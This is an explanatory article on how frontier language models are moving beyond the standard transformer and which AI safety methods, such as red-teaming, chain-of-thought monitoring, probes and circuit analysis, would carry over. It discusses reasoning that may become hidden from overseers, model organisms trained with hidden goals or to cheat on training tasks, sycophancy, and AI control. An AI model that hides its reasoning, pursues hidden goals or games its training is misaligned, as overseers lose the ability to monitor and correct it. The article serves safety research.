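# AI safety research and the risk that frontier models move beyond the standard transformer

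## The standard transformer and what safety research takes from it

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through error, misuse or goals their developers never intended. Most recent work concerns large language models, which learn to predict text, and almost all of those models have been transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer, a kind of neural network, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for machine translation. Safety researchers have since studied it so closely that some of their methods work only on parts specific to it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, developed and tested their methods mostly on transformers that write from left to right, according to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

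Suppose a research group has money to employ ten people for three years. They could test models from the outside, improve training data, monitor the reasoning that models write down, or map the internal parts that produce a dangerous behaviour. The group does not know what architecture models will use in three years. The map may be the most useful of these projects if developers keep the transformer, but it may describe only models no longer in use if they replace the parts it covers. Waiting to find out is also risky, because the models in use today need oversight now. To choose well, the group has to know which methods depend on which parts of the transformer.

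### One token's path through the model

A standard transformer is a stack of layers, each with full softmax attention and a dense feed-forward block. The model runs the stack once per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For example, given the text "The dogs in the garden", the model runs the stack on the last token, "garden", to predict what comes next.

The model first looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for "garden". Vaswani and colleagues used 512 numbers per token, and large models can use tens of thousands. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the original design also adds sine and cosine values that mark the token's position.

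The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez and colleagues write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, Attn and MLP are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Because each block only adds, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have written. A researcher can therefore split a prediction into contributions and ask which block supplied what.

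Much of the interpretability work on transformers starts from this property. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, and notes that a completely linear stream is very unusual among neural networks. The stream has no preferred axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream, since there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. The stream also carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, the feed-forward blocks so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

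Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Each attention head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. It then computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The dot product of the query for "garden" with the key of each token gives one score per token. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. A mask then sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so that information flows only forwards. Softmax turns the scores into non-negative weights that sum to one, and the head's result is the weighted average of the values. A head that tracks grammatical number might put most of its weight on "dogs", which brings the information "plural" to the position where the model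 predicts "is" or "are".

A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original model. Elhage and colleagues showed that the layer's output is the sum of its heads' separate contributions. Within each head, the calculation of which tokens to read can also be separated from the calculation of what to copy. Researchers can therefore name, study and switch off a single head.

Since later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, the keys and values for "The dogs in the" stay the same as the text grows. The model stores them in the KV cache and looks them up for each new token. The cache gets expensive. From the formula that Tan, Shen and colleagues give in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), one text of $T$ tokens needs

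$$M_{\mathrm{KV}} = 2\,T\,L\,H\,d\,s$$

bytes, with $L$ layers, $H$ stored heads per layer, $d$ numbers per head and $s$ bytes per number; the 2 counts keys and values. A model with 32 layers, 8 stored heads of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number would need about 13 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. The work of reading in a prompt grows faster still, with the square of its length. Many current models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values among heads or by compressing them. They still keep one entry per token, and for safety research that is the important part, because a researcher can find the entry for "dogs" and delete or replace it.

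After attention comes the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In the original design, it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and projects the result back to 512. "Dense" means that the block uses all its weights for every token. Attention mostly routes information, while feed-forward blocks often transform it or retrieve facts. Researchers understand attention better than feed-forward blocks, which Elhage and colleagues left out of their small models because they had had much less success with them.

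A final matrix at the top of the stack converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, say "are", appends it to the text and runs the stack again. The depth of the stack limits how many dependent steps the model can compute between one written token and the next. A calculation that needs more steps has to pass through text, which is why developers let models write out their reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) contrasts this practice with designs meant to keep the reasoning inside the network.

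### Departures from the standard design

Most changes to this design are meant to reduce cost or increase speed. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* shows that released models already include many of them.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts, and adds a router that activates a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get one score per expert. The layer then runs the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. One of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active for each token. Attention can remain unchanged. In the layer that *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes, every token goes through the same attention before it reaches the router.

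Sparse attention limits which cache entries a query can attend to. The sliding-window version allows only a fixed number of the most recent tokens, while other versions score the stored entries by content and keep the highest-scoring ones. The softmax formula still applies, but only over the selected tokens, so a head cannot retrieve "dogs" if it is not among them.

Linear-attention and state-space layers go further and replace both softmax attention and its cache. They compress earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. In the basic form of linear attention the state is a matrix, and each new token adds the product of its key and value to it:

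$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\,v_t^{\top}$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that transforms the key, and the model reads the state by multiplying it with a transformed query. State-space layers come from the mathematics of dynamical systems and use a similar update, $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$, where $A$ controls how much of the old state $h_{t-1}$ persists and $B$ controls how the new input $x_t$ enters. In Mamba, a widely used version, the input helps set those quantities. Tan and colleagues distinguish how much history a memory covers from whether anyone can look up a particular item in it. A fixed-size state may carry traces of the entire text, but it has no entry for "dogs".

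Hybrid models mix full attention with linear-attention or state-space layers, which keeps some of full attention's ability to look up earlier tokens while using less compute and memory. *Speed Always Wins* (2025) distinguishes hybrids that mix these mechanisms between layers from those that mix them inside a single layer. Jamba, for instance, has roughly one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Hybrids change how many conventional attention heads a model has and where they are.

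Recurrent depth changes the rule that the model runs its stack once per token. A model of this kind, also called a looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer, with which *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) begins its history of looped designs. Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues at NVIDIA, in *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026), give the effective depth at $k$ loops as

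$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}(k) = L_{\mathrm{in}} + k\,L_{\mathrm{rec}} + L_{\mathrm{out}}$$

A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding parameters. One set of models has 14 input layers, 24 looped layers and 14 output layers, which makes 52 layers with one loop and 124 with four. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) defines a looped transformer so that one with a single loop is an ordinary transformer. Each looped attention layer normally keeps a separate KV cache for each loop. The main attraction, according to *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), is that the model can do arbitrarily many computations before it emits a token, without needing training examples of written reasoning.

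Diffusion language models change the order in which text is generated. A common type starts from a row of masks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps a few predictions and repeats until the text is complete. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, stress that diffusion specifies how to train a network and sample from it but leaves the architecture open. The network may well be a transformer, though one without the causal mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. Without that mask, stored keys and values go out of date as later tokens change. *Retrofitting Linear Attention into Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that bidirectional attention therefore rules out ordinary KV caching. Many systems compromise by generating blocks from left to right and using diffusion within each block, so that they can cache the finished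 blocks.

A model can depart from the standard transformer in several ways at once. The larger of the two models that Ladhak and colleagues trained is a hybrid with mixture-of-experts layers and recurrent depth.

### Five levels of dependence

Safety methods differ in how much of this machinery they need. Some need only inputs and outputs. In a red-teaming exercise, testers send prompts to try to coax a model into giving dangerous help, then judge its replies. The exercise would run unchanged on a network of any design. Such methods provide weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues observe, a behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

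Other methods need control of the training data or objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions. This process doesn't require attention heads or caches, but it assumes that developers can adjust the model towards answers that score well. The usual algorithms do this using the probability that the model assigned to each answer. That probability is intractable for diffusion models, so Kuleshov and colleagues describe estimates that can be used instead.

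A chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. A person or another model can monitor it for signs of a plan to deceive the user, but only if they can read the reasoning. Barez and colleagues reasonably list the monitoring of deceptive intentions among behavioural evaluations, since the chain of thought is output like any other. Unlike red-teaming, though, monitoring also requires that the text reflect the computation behind the answer. The standard transformer's limited depth gives some reason to expect this for long problems, but no guarantee, and a model can still do a good deal of computation within one pass of the stack.

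Other methods need activation vectors, the numbers inside the network while it runs. The simplest is steering, in which a researcher finds a direction $v$ that corresponds to some concept and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, also use activation vectors. All three methods require access to the activations and a concept that takes a fairly simple geometric form there. Any neural network has activations, but researchers have to measure whether a new design represents concepts in such a simple form.

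The most demanding methods need named components, such as particular attention heads or cache entries. They typically produce a circuit, a set of components shown to carry out a particular computation together. One well-known circuit lets a small language model finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its description is largely a list of attention heads and what each one passes on. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are another standard example. Descriptions like these would not apply to a model without attention heads.

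This order suggests the hypothesis that methods that need more specific parts will be broken by more design changes. The predictions below are based only on what each design alters.

| What the method needs | Departures that alter it |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | None directly, though recurrent depth adds a setting that testers must cover |
| Control of training data or objective | Diffusion, for algorithms that use the probability of an answer |
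| Readable written reasoning | Recurrent depth and, less clearly, diffusion |
| Activation vectors | Recurrent depth and diffusion, which give several vectors per token at the same layer; mixture of experts, where an added vector can change which experts run |
| Named components | All of them, each for different components |

Even the top row is complicated by a 4-billion-parameter model from Ladhak and colleagues, which scores an estimated 18 on a general index of ability with one loop and 29 with four. A tester who ran it with only one loop would have missed much of what the same weights can do.

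The ranking itself may also be wrong for some designs. A looped transformer still has attention heads and caches, so a circuit might survive in it while the written reasoning becomes much less useful to an overseer. A move to linear attention would probably disrupt the circuit more than the written reasoning. The ranking may therefore hold on average over many possible designs but fail for the one that developers adopt. If so, a group with a fixed budget would do better to ask which change is likely than to trust the ranking.

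A change to part of the architecture does not by itself determine whether a method fails. Researchers say a method or finding transfers when it still works or holds in another architecture, with or without adaptation, and either can transfer without the other. For example, a procedure for tracing circuits might work well on a hybrid model and show that the model lacks the circuit the procedure found in a standard transformer.

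## How far frontier models have already moved from the standard transformer

In 2024 a leading open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, could still be a standard transformer in almost every respect. By late 2026 the largest models from NVIDIA, Alibaba and DeepSeek used experts instead of dense feed-forward blocks, and used full attention in only some of their layers or in none. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have changed as much, but these companies publish little about architecture, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which lag a little behind the frontier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one family of open-weight models, estimates that they reason about as well as the best closed models did three to six months earlier.

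### What long texts cost

Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, is a good baseline. Ian Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, remembers it as "a clean, smooth stack of repeated Transformer modules". Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, each with full softmax attention and a dense feed-forward block. It departs from the 2017 design mainly in that its 128 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. With 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, each token of text adds

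$$2 \times 126 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 516{,}096 \text{ bytes}$$

to the KV cache. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 52 gigabytes of fast memory for a single user. The model also uses all 405 billion parameters for every token.

These demands mattered less when people mostly asked chatbots short questions. Reasoning models now write very long chains of thought, and agents work for hours through files, web pages and the output of other programs. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the quadratic growth of attention's computation as a prohibitive bottleneck for this kind of work. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) put more weight on storage. Sparse attention had by then greatly reduced the computation, but a provider still has to keep agents' caches on disk between requests and move them back into fast memory. It also notes that agents read far more text than they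 write, so reading the prompt has become a large expense.

### Experts and cheaper memory

Developers have cut the computation per token mainly with mixture-of-experts layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its largest model, describes 512 experts per expert layer, of which 22 run for each token. The model uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters per token. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 32 billion of about a trillion. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is the largest model in Raschka's gallery, at 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3 but uses an eighth as many per token.

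Developers agree much less about what should replace full attention. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, built by Alibaba's Qwen team, has 45 linear-attention layers and 15 full-attention layers, arranged in repeating groups of three linear layers and one full layer. The 27-billion-parameter version has dense feed-forward blocks but keeps the three-to-one ratio over its 64 layers.

The linear layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Basic linear attention adds every new key and value to its state, so older contents gradually blur together. Gated DeltaNet reads out what the state already returns for the current key and writes only the correction:

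$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t\left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t\right)^{\top}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly it writes to the state. Moonshot's finer-grained version, Kimi Delta Attention, has a separate forgetting rate for each channel of the key, so it can preserve some features while forgetting others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

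Gated DeltaNet layers, which are linear layers, have no attention weights. This limits methods such as *TokenGate* (2026), which drops unneeded tokens from a prompt and includes a step that adjusts attention scores. On a small Qwen3.5 model, *TokenGate* applied that step only to the full-attention layers and let the linear layers build their state from the remaining tokens.

Three teams independently settled on three linear layers for every attention layer, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training these models. A one-to-one ratio wastes memory on caches, while seven to one makes the model worse at recalling details. Removing the linear layers multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, compared with about 82 for removing the attention layers. The comparison is uneven because there are three times as many linear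 layers to remove, but it still suggests that the model relies on them to predict text and that they don't merely save money.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that use even less attention. They mostly alternate Mamba-2 layers, a kind of state-space layer, with expert layers, and keep a few full-attention layers so that information can pass directly between any two tokens. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, each Mamba-2 layer has 256 heads with a state of 64 by 128 numbers, or about 2.1 million numbers in total. An attention layer in the same model stores 512 numbers per token, so its cache reaches that size at 4,096 tokens. The Mamba-2 layer therefore saves memory only on longer sequences, and at a million tokens it needs less than half a per cent of what the attention layer would.

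NVIDIA reports that, with 8,000-token prompts and 64,000-token outputs, the model produces text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6. It is only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. Some of the gap may come from software, because NVIDIA ran its own model on a different inference program from the others. NVIDIA seems to think the design is worth keeping, since *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes newer models of the same hybrid type.

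Other developers keep softmax attention but restrict which tokens it covers. Marin, an open project, finished pretraining a 535-billion-parameter model in November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains that the model uses softmax attention in all 48 layers. Three of every four layers attend only to the latest 2,048 tokens, and the fourth attends to the full context.

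In DeepSeek's V4, some layers use learned weights to merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. A small scoring network then ranks the merged entries against the current query, and the layer attends to the highest-ranked ones together with a window of recent, unmerged tokens. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. Merging also means that the cache no longer holds one entry per token, as it did after most earlier efforts to shrink it. Once a token has left the recent window, a researcher can no longer delete or replace its entry without affecting the neighbouring tokens.

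DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, splits its 40 layers into two halves. The upper 20 take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20 instead of their own inputs, so the model can process most of a prompt with only its lower half. Some layers also reuse an earlier layer's cache entries. The long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about 1/580 of Llama 3's, though part of that saving comes from storing numbers in about 4 bits instead of 16. The model also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables indexed by the last two to four tokens. These tables may do some of the factual recall that feed-forward blocks do in a standard transformer.

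The table compares the models. Its cache figures, except DeepSeek's, are calculated from the published dimensions at 2 bytes per number.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Feed-forward part | How layers read earlier tokens | Cache added per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | all 405 billion | dense | full attention in 126 layers | 516 kB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 of 550 billion | 22 of 512 experts | mostly Mamba-2, a few full-attention layers | 1 kB per attention layer |
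| Qwen3.5 397B | 17 of 397 billion | 10 of 512 experts, plus 1 always on | 45 Gated DeltaNet layers, 15 full-attention layers | 31 kB |
| Marin 535B | 23 of 535 billion | 8 of 384 experts, plus 2 always on | 36 sliding-window layers, 12 full-attention layers | 37 kB, plus a fixed amount for the windows |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 of 552 billion, or 8 when reading a prompt | mixture of experts | sliding window in all 40 layers, sparse long-range attention in 38 | 0.9 kB, plus a fixed amount for the windows |

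### A wider residual stream and switchable attention

DeepSeek has changed the residual stream as well. V4 keeps several parallel streams for each token, which form the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$, and updates them by

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\,\mathcal{F}_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is an attention or expert layer. $A_\ell$ blends the streams into a single input for the layer, $C_\ell$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another. The model computes all three from the token's own streams. Each row and column of $B_\ell$ sums to one, which stops the mixing from amplifying the signal and destabilising training.

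Researchers can split V4's streams into contributions from each layer, as they can in a standard transformer, because the mixing is linear once the coefficients are fixed. But the coefficients differ from token to token and depend on the streams' contents, which a researcher might want to alter. Elhage and colleagues' description of the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own fits V4 less well than it fits Llama 3.

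*Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026) presents Oryx, a design from Carnegie Mellon University and Google Research that can switch between attention and a linear layer from one token to the next. At every step, each layer updates both a KV cache and a fixed-size state using the same keys and values, then reads from the cache in attention mode or the state in linear mode. The two modes share at least 90% of their weights. During training, the researchers split each text into chunks and randomly assigned a mode to each chunk, so that the model learned to continue from either the cache or the state.

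In tests with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Oryx retrieved information about as well as a transformer while processing fewer than 10% of the tokens in attention mode. It keeps the full cache, so it saves computation but not memory. Li and colleagues suggest that such a model could write its reasoning in the linear mode, which takes less computation, and switch to attention for the answer. An overseer would then have to know which mode the model was using when it wrote a given passage.

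### Why developers don't change everything

New designs also have drawbacks. The Marin team had 768 chips from July and wanted the best possible model by December. Two earlier training runs had ended within 1% of their predicted loss, and Dial reasoned that this evidence of stability would not carry over to a very different architecture. The team also wanted a model similar enough to those in the literature that published lessons about reinforcement learning would apply to it.

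Software also slows the move away from the standard transformer. A new kind of layer needs fast low-level code, and Barber argues that developers have to optimise that code at least partly before they can tell whether the layer is worth exploring. The linear layers that make Qwen3.5 cheap to run also made it hard to train, and *What Broke & Why* traces a crash during training to the code they require. These obstacles favour changes that save a lot of money and leave the rest of the model unchanged, which is roughly the pattern in the open-weight models.

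### The report on GPT-6 Astra

Closed models are harder to describe, and the most consequential recent claim about one of them rests largely on an anonymous source. On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the source knew about Astra's development. Dong (2026), who summarised the report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, writes that repeated passes through the same layers reportedly give Astra some of the ability of a much larger model. According to the same summary, OpenAI was limiting the number of passes to keep the chain of thought visible, and other laboratories were discussing the technique.

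Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". In another part of the reply, quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026), he said OpenAI has worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models. He considers such monitoring fragile and getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He also said OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture, according to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026).

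OpenAI's reply therefore confirms a limit on depth but neither confirms nor denies that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim asked for more detail, the company pointed back to Pachocki's post. Kahn treats the looping as fact, at least for part of the model, and writes that Pachocki and several colleagues defended it as limited. If that paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI's researchers have more or less conceded that Astra loops. A week later, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Astra probably uses some recurrence, but how many loops it runs, and over which layers, is unknown.

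Pachocki's figure doesn't settle this. OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a depth. An ordinary transformer with twice as many layers would also fit the figure. In the looped models that Ladhak and colleagues trained, doubling the single-loop depth would allow three loops but not four. The figure does rule out a model that loops dozens of times before each word, which is the kind most likely to make written reasoning unnecessary. Astra's system card reports some loss of monitorability, though Raschka sees no evidence that looping caused it.

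If the report is right, Astra is far larger than the looped models with public weights. Raschka's examples include Nanbeige4.2-3B and ByteDance's Ouro, each with about 3 billion parameters. Open-weight models are therefore weak evidence about recurrent depth in frontier models, though they are fairly good evidence about mixture-of-experts and hybrid designs.

OpenAI is also investing in architecture more generally. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google to head OpenAI's architecture research, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). Huxiu links the appointment to a complaint that transformers are good at looking back over old text but poor at keeping an up-to-date internal picture of a changing situation. A design that addressed this complaint of limited capability might depart further from the standard transformer than anything developers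 have adopted to save memory. The appointment alone is weak evidence that OpenAI is close to such a design.

### Are these still transformers?

Many of the people who build these models would say they are still transformers. *DeepSeek-V4* states that the series retains the transformer architecture, and NVIDIA describes Qwen3.5 as "an optimized transformer architecture", although three quarters of its layers have no softmax attention. On this view, the overall design has hardly changed since 2017. Some blocks move information between tokens, others process each token separately, and all of them write to a residual stream. Models with recurrent depth also fit this design, since the layers they loop are ordinary transformer layers.

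Li and colleagues give a better reason than the label to think the change may be shallow. Softmax attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet all use learned matrices to compute queries, keys and values, or close equivalents, from the residual stream. They differ in how they store and look up the key-value pairs. Oryx shows that one set of keys and values can serve both attention and recurrent memory, at least in small models trained for the purpose. If large hybrids also represent information much as transformers do, they may differ from transformers less than a list of their components suggests.

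The broad definition is reasonable, but it covers models that differ greatly in what a researcher can work with. In Qwen3.5, a researcher can add a steering vector to the residual stream at any of the 60 layers. Editing what the model has stored about the word "dogs" in a text is harder, because only 15 layers keep a separate entry for it. The other 45 keep only a state that mixes it with the rest of the text.

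## The view that most safety research will carry over

Optimists argue that most safety research never relied on the parts of the transformer that developers are now replacing, and that researchers can repeat much of the rest on new models. For example, a researcher can no longer edit the entry for "dogs" in most layers of Qwen3.5, but can still test the model, retrain it and read what it writes.

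In a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, Tim Hua argues that research on aligning language models would still reduce the risk even if the first AI capable of taking over from humans were not a language model. Hua was planning to do such research and wanted to check that it would stay useful. The scenario involves a bigger change than any that developers have made so far. He describes two ways the research could help. In direct transfer, researchers apply the same work to the new system. In indirect transfer, aligned language models help people to train, monitor and control the new system.

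Hua defines a language model by its training, first on large amounts of data about the world and then through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Hybrid models and looped transformers are therefore still language models. Hua's alternatives differ more, such as systems that learn mainly by updating a memory bank, mixtures of neural networks and symbolic programs, or AIs that learn to act before they know much about the world. Research that still applies to systems that different should usually still apply after a switch from attention to Mamba-2. Research that relies on written reasoning is an exception, because recurrent depth could make that reasoning less informative in a model that Hua would still call a language model.

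### Rerunning the research

Hua assumes that the new system is at least as capable as current models, though not wildly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things. Under these assumptions, evaluations, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or a tendency to scheme, would transfer most easily because they need only the system's inputs and outputs. Automated auditors such as Petri, which use one model to probe another for bad behaviour, would also work unchanged.

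Experiments with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it, would take more work. In one, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and tested ways of uncovering it. In another, they let a model cheat on badly designed training tasks and looked at how it behaved elsewhere. Hua thinks researchers could repeat both on another kind of AI, perhaps with the same training tasks. After looking through recent papers, Hua concludes that most alignment research that doesn't involve the chain of thought could be replicated this way.

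But rerunning an experiment on a new architecture may give a different result. Suppose a probe exposes the hidden goal in nine out of ten transformers. When a new architecture arrives, researchers will still know how to build the test case and score the result, but they won't know how often the probe will work, if at all, until they have trained new model organisms and tried it. Developers may have released the new model by then. Hua expects AI coding assistants to do much of this work, which would make it cheaper, but outsiders would still need access to the model. They can't retrain GPT-6 Astra, for example, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights.

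The new answer may also be misleading, because other systems might generalise differently from language models. Hua gives the example of a personality test that reliably identifies sycophantic language models, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. The same test might predict nothing about another kind of AI, even though it would run without errors and produce normal-looking scores. Researchers would need a new study to compare the scores with the new system's behaviour in use. Model organisms have a similar weakness. A flaw that researchers train into a model may differ from one that arises by accident, and a change of design could widen or narrow the difference. Hua admits that it is hard to say in advance how likely these failures are.

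### Learning and search

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan concerns AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A co-author replied to Hua that the plan treats "learning + search", rather than language models, as the relevant paradigm. In the co-author's view, much alignment research assumes only that a system learns. Work on AI control, which tries to limit the harm that an untrustworthy AI could do, often assumes even less, only that the AI is a program running on a computer. The co-author made an exception for methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

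In the plan, Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithmic innovations that make the process more efficient. By this definition, replacing softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet is an algorithmic innovation within the paradigm. They give two examples of what would fall outside it: systems that make minimal use of learning, and human minds uploaded to computers.

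Much of the plan follows from the emphasis on learning. Training an AI requires a signal that separates good actions from bad ones, and people will struggle to provide it once the AI knows more than they do. The plan therefore uses AI to help, for instance by having two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Such oversight takes a lot of resources, so a monitor that needs fewer would check most outputs and pass on only the suspicious ones. None of these steps requires the attention heads or KV cache of a standard transformer.

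Shah and colleagues assume that this paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future, and they argue for this in detail up to 2030. They expect computation, data and efficiency to keep improving, and they think any rival paradigm would start far behind in expertise and investment. They acknowledge that rising costs give developers a reason to seek cheaper alternatives. Those costs have since helped change the architecture of open-weight models, but the new designs still depend on learning at scale. Shah and colleagues say that many of their plans would "no longer be appropriate" if a new paradigm took over.

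They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that capabilities won't jump suddenly when computation and research effort grow gradually. This would help safety methods carry over, since researchers could test them on each generation of models before relying on them for the next. The residual stream may help too, because it lets developers replace some layers while keeping others, which creates intermediate models to study. But the assumption doesn't limit how quickly one generation follows another. If AI greatly accelerates research, many generations could arrive within a year.

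Even with its broad definition, the plan depends on architecture in at least one place. Goal drift is the risk that an AI's goals change as it reasons and forms new concepts during use. Shah and colleagues set this risk aside, partly because current architectures sacrifice long sequential computation so that developers can train them on many tokens in parallel. They suggest that reasoning powerful enough to cause goal drift may require significant architectural innovation. Recurrent depth is a step in that direction, though a small one if Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Shah and colleagues also cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, but that evidence is out of date because AI scores have risen greatly since then. Goal drift could therefore become a practical concern without a change of paradigm.

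### Interpretability methods and the ideas behind them

Interpretability is a harder case for this view, because it deals directly with a model's internal parts. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, was asked whether the field's work would become obsolete if something else replaced transformers. Casper said it would be a problem but not a great worry, because some methods work on any model and others have close analogues. Casper's example was ROME, a method for changing a fact that a language model has learned. The method is specific to transformers, but it uses two ideas that also apply to other architectures.

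The first idea is causal tracing, which locates the fact. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its activations. They then add noise to the embeddings for "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer predicts "Paris", and restore the saved activations a few at a time. The activations that bring "Paris" back show where the model retrieved the fact. This procedure works on any network whose activations a researcher can save and replace.

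The other is rank-one editing. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ receives a vector $k$ that stands for the Eiffel Tower, and a researcher wants it to return a new vector $v$, which leads to "Rome". The simplest edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, while any input at right angles to $k$ gives the same output as before. ROME refines this formula to disturb other facts less, and applies it to a matrix in one dense feed-forward block. In a mixture-of-experts model, a researcher would first have to find which experts store the fact. The algebra is the same for any matrix. A Gated DeltaNet layer makes the same kind of correction to its state at every token, although the state stores information from the current input rather than from training.

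Hua makes a similar argument about sparse decomposition, which breaks a model's activity into many components, only a few of them active at once, and interprets each by the contexts that activate it. A basic sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $h$, computes features $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b)$ and reconstructs the vector as $\hat{h} = W_d f$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

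where the second term pushes most features to zero. The vector $h$ could come from any neural network. Researchers have also found faults in the method that have nothing to do with transformers. For example, the penalty makes active features too weak. If a single feature has a true strength of $a$ and a direction of length one, the loss is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. JumpReLU, a later version, avoids this by setting weak features to zero and leaving strong ones at full strength. Hua expects such improvements to be useful for other designs as well.

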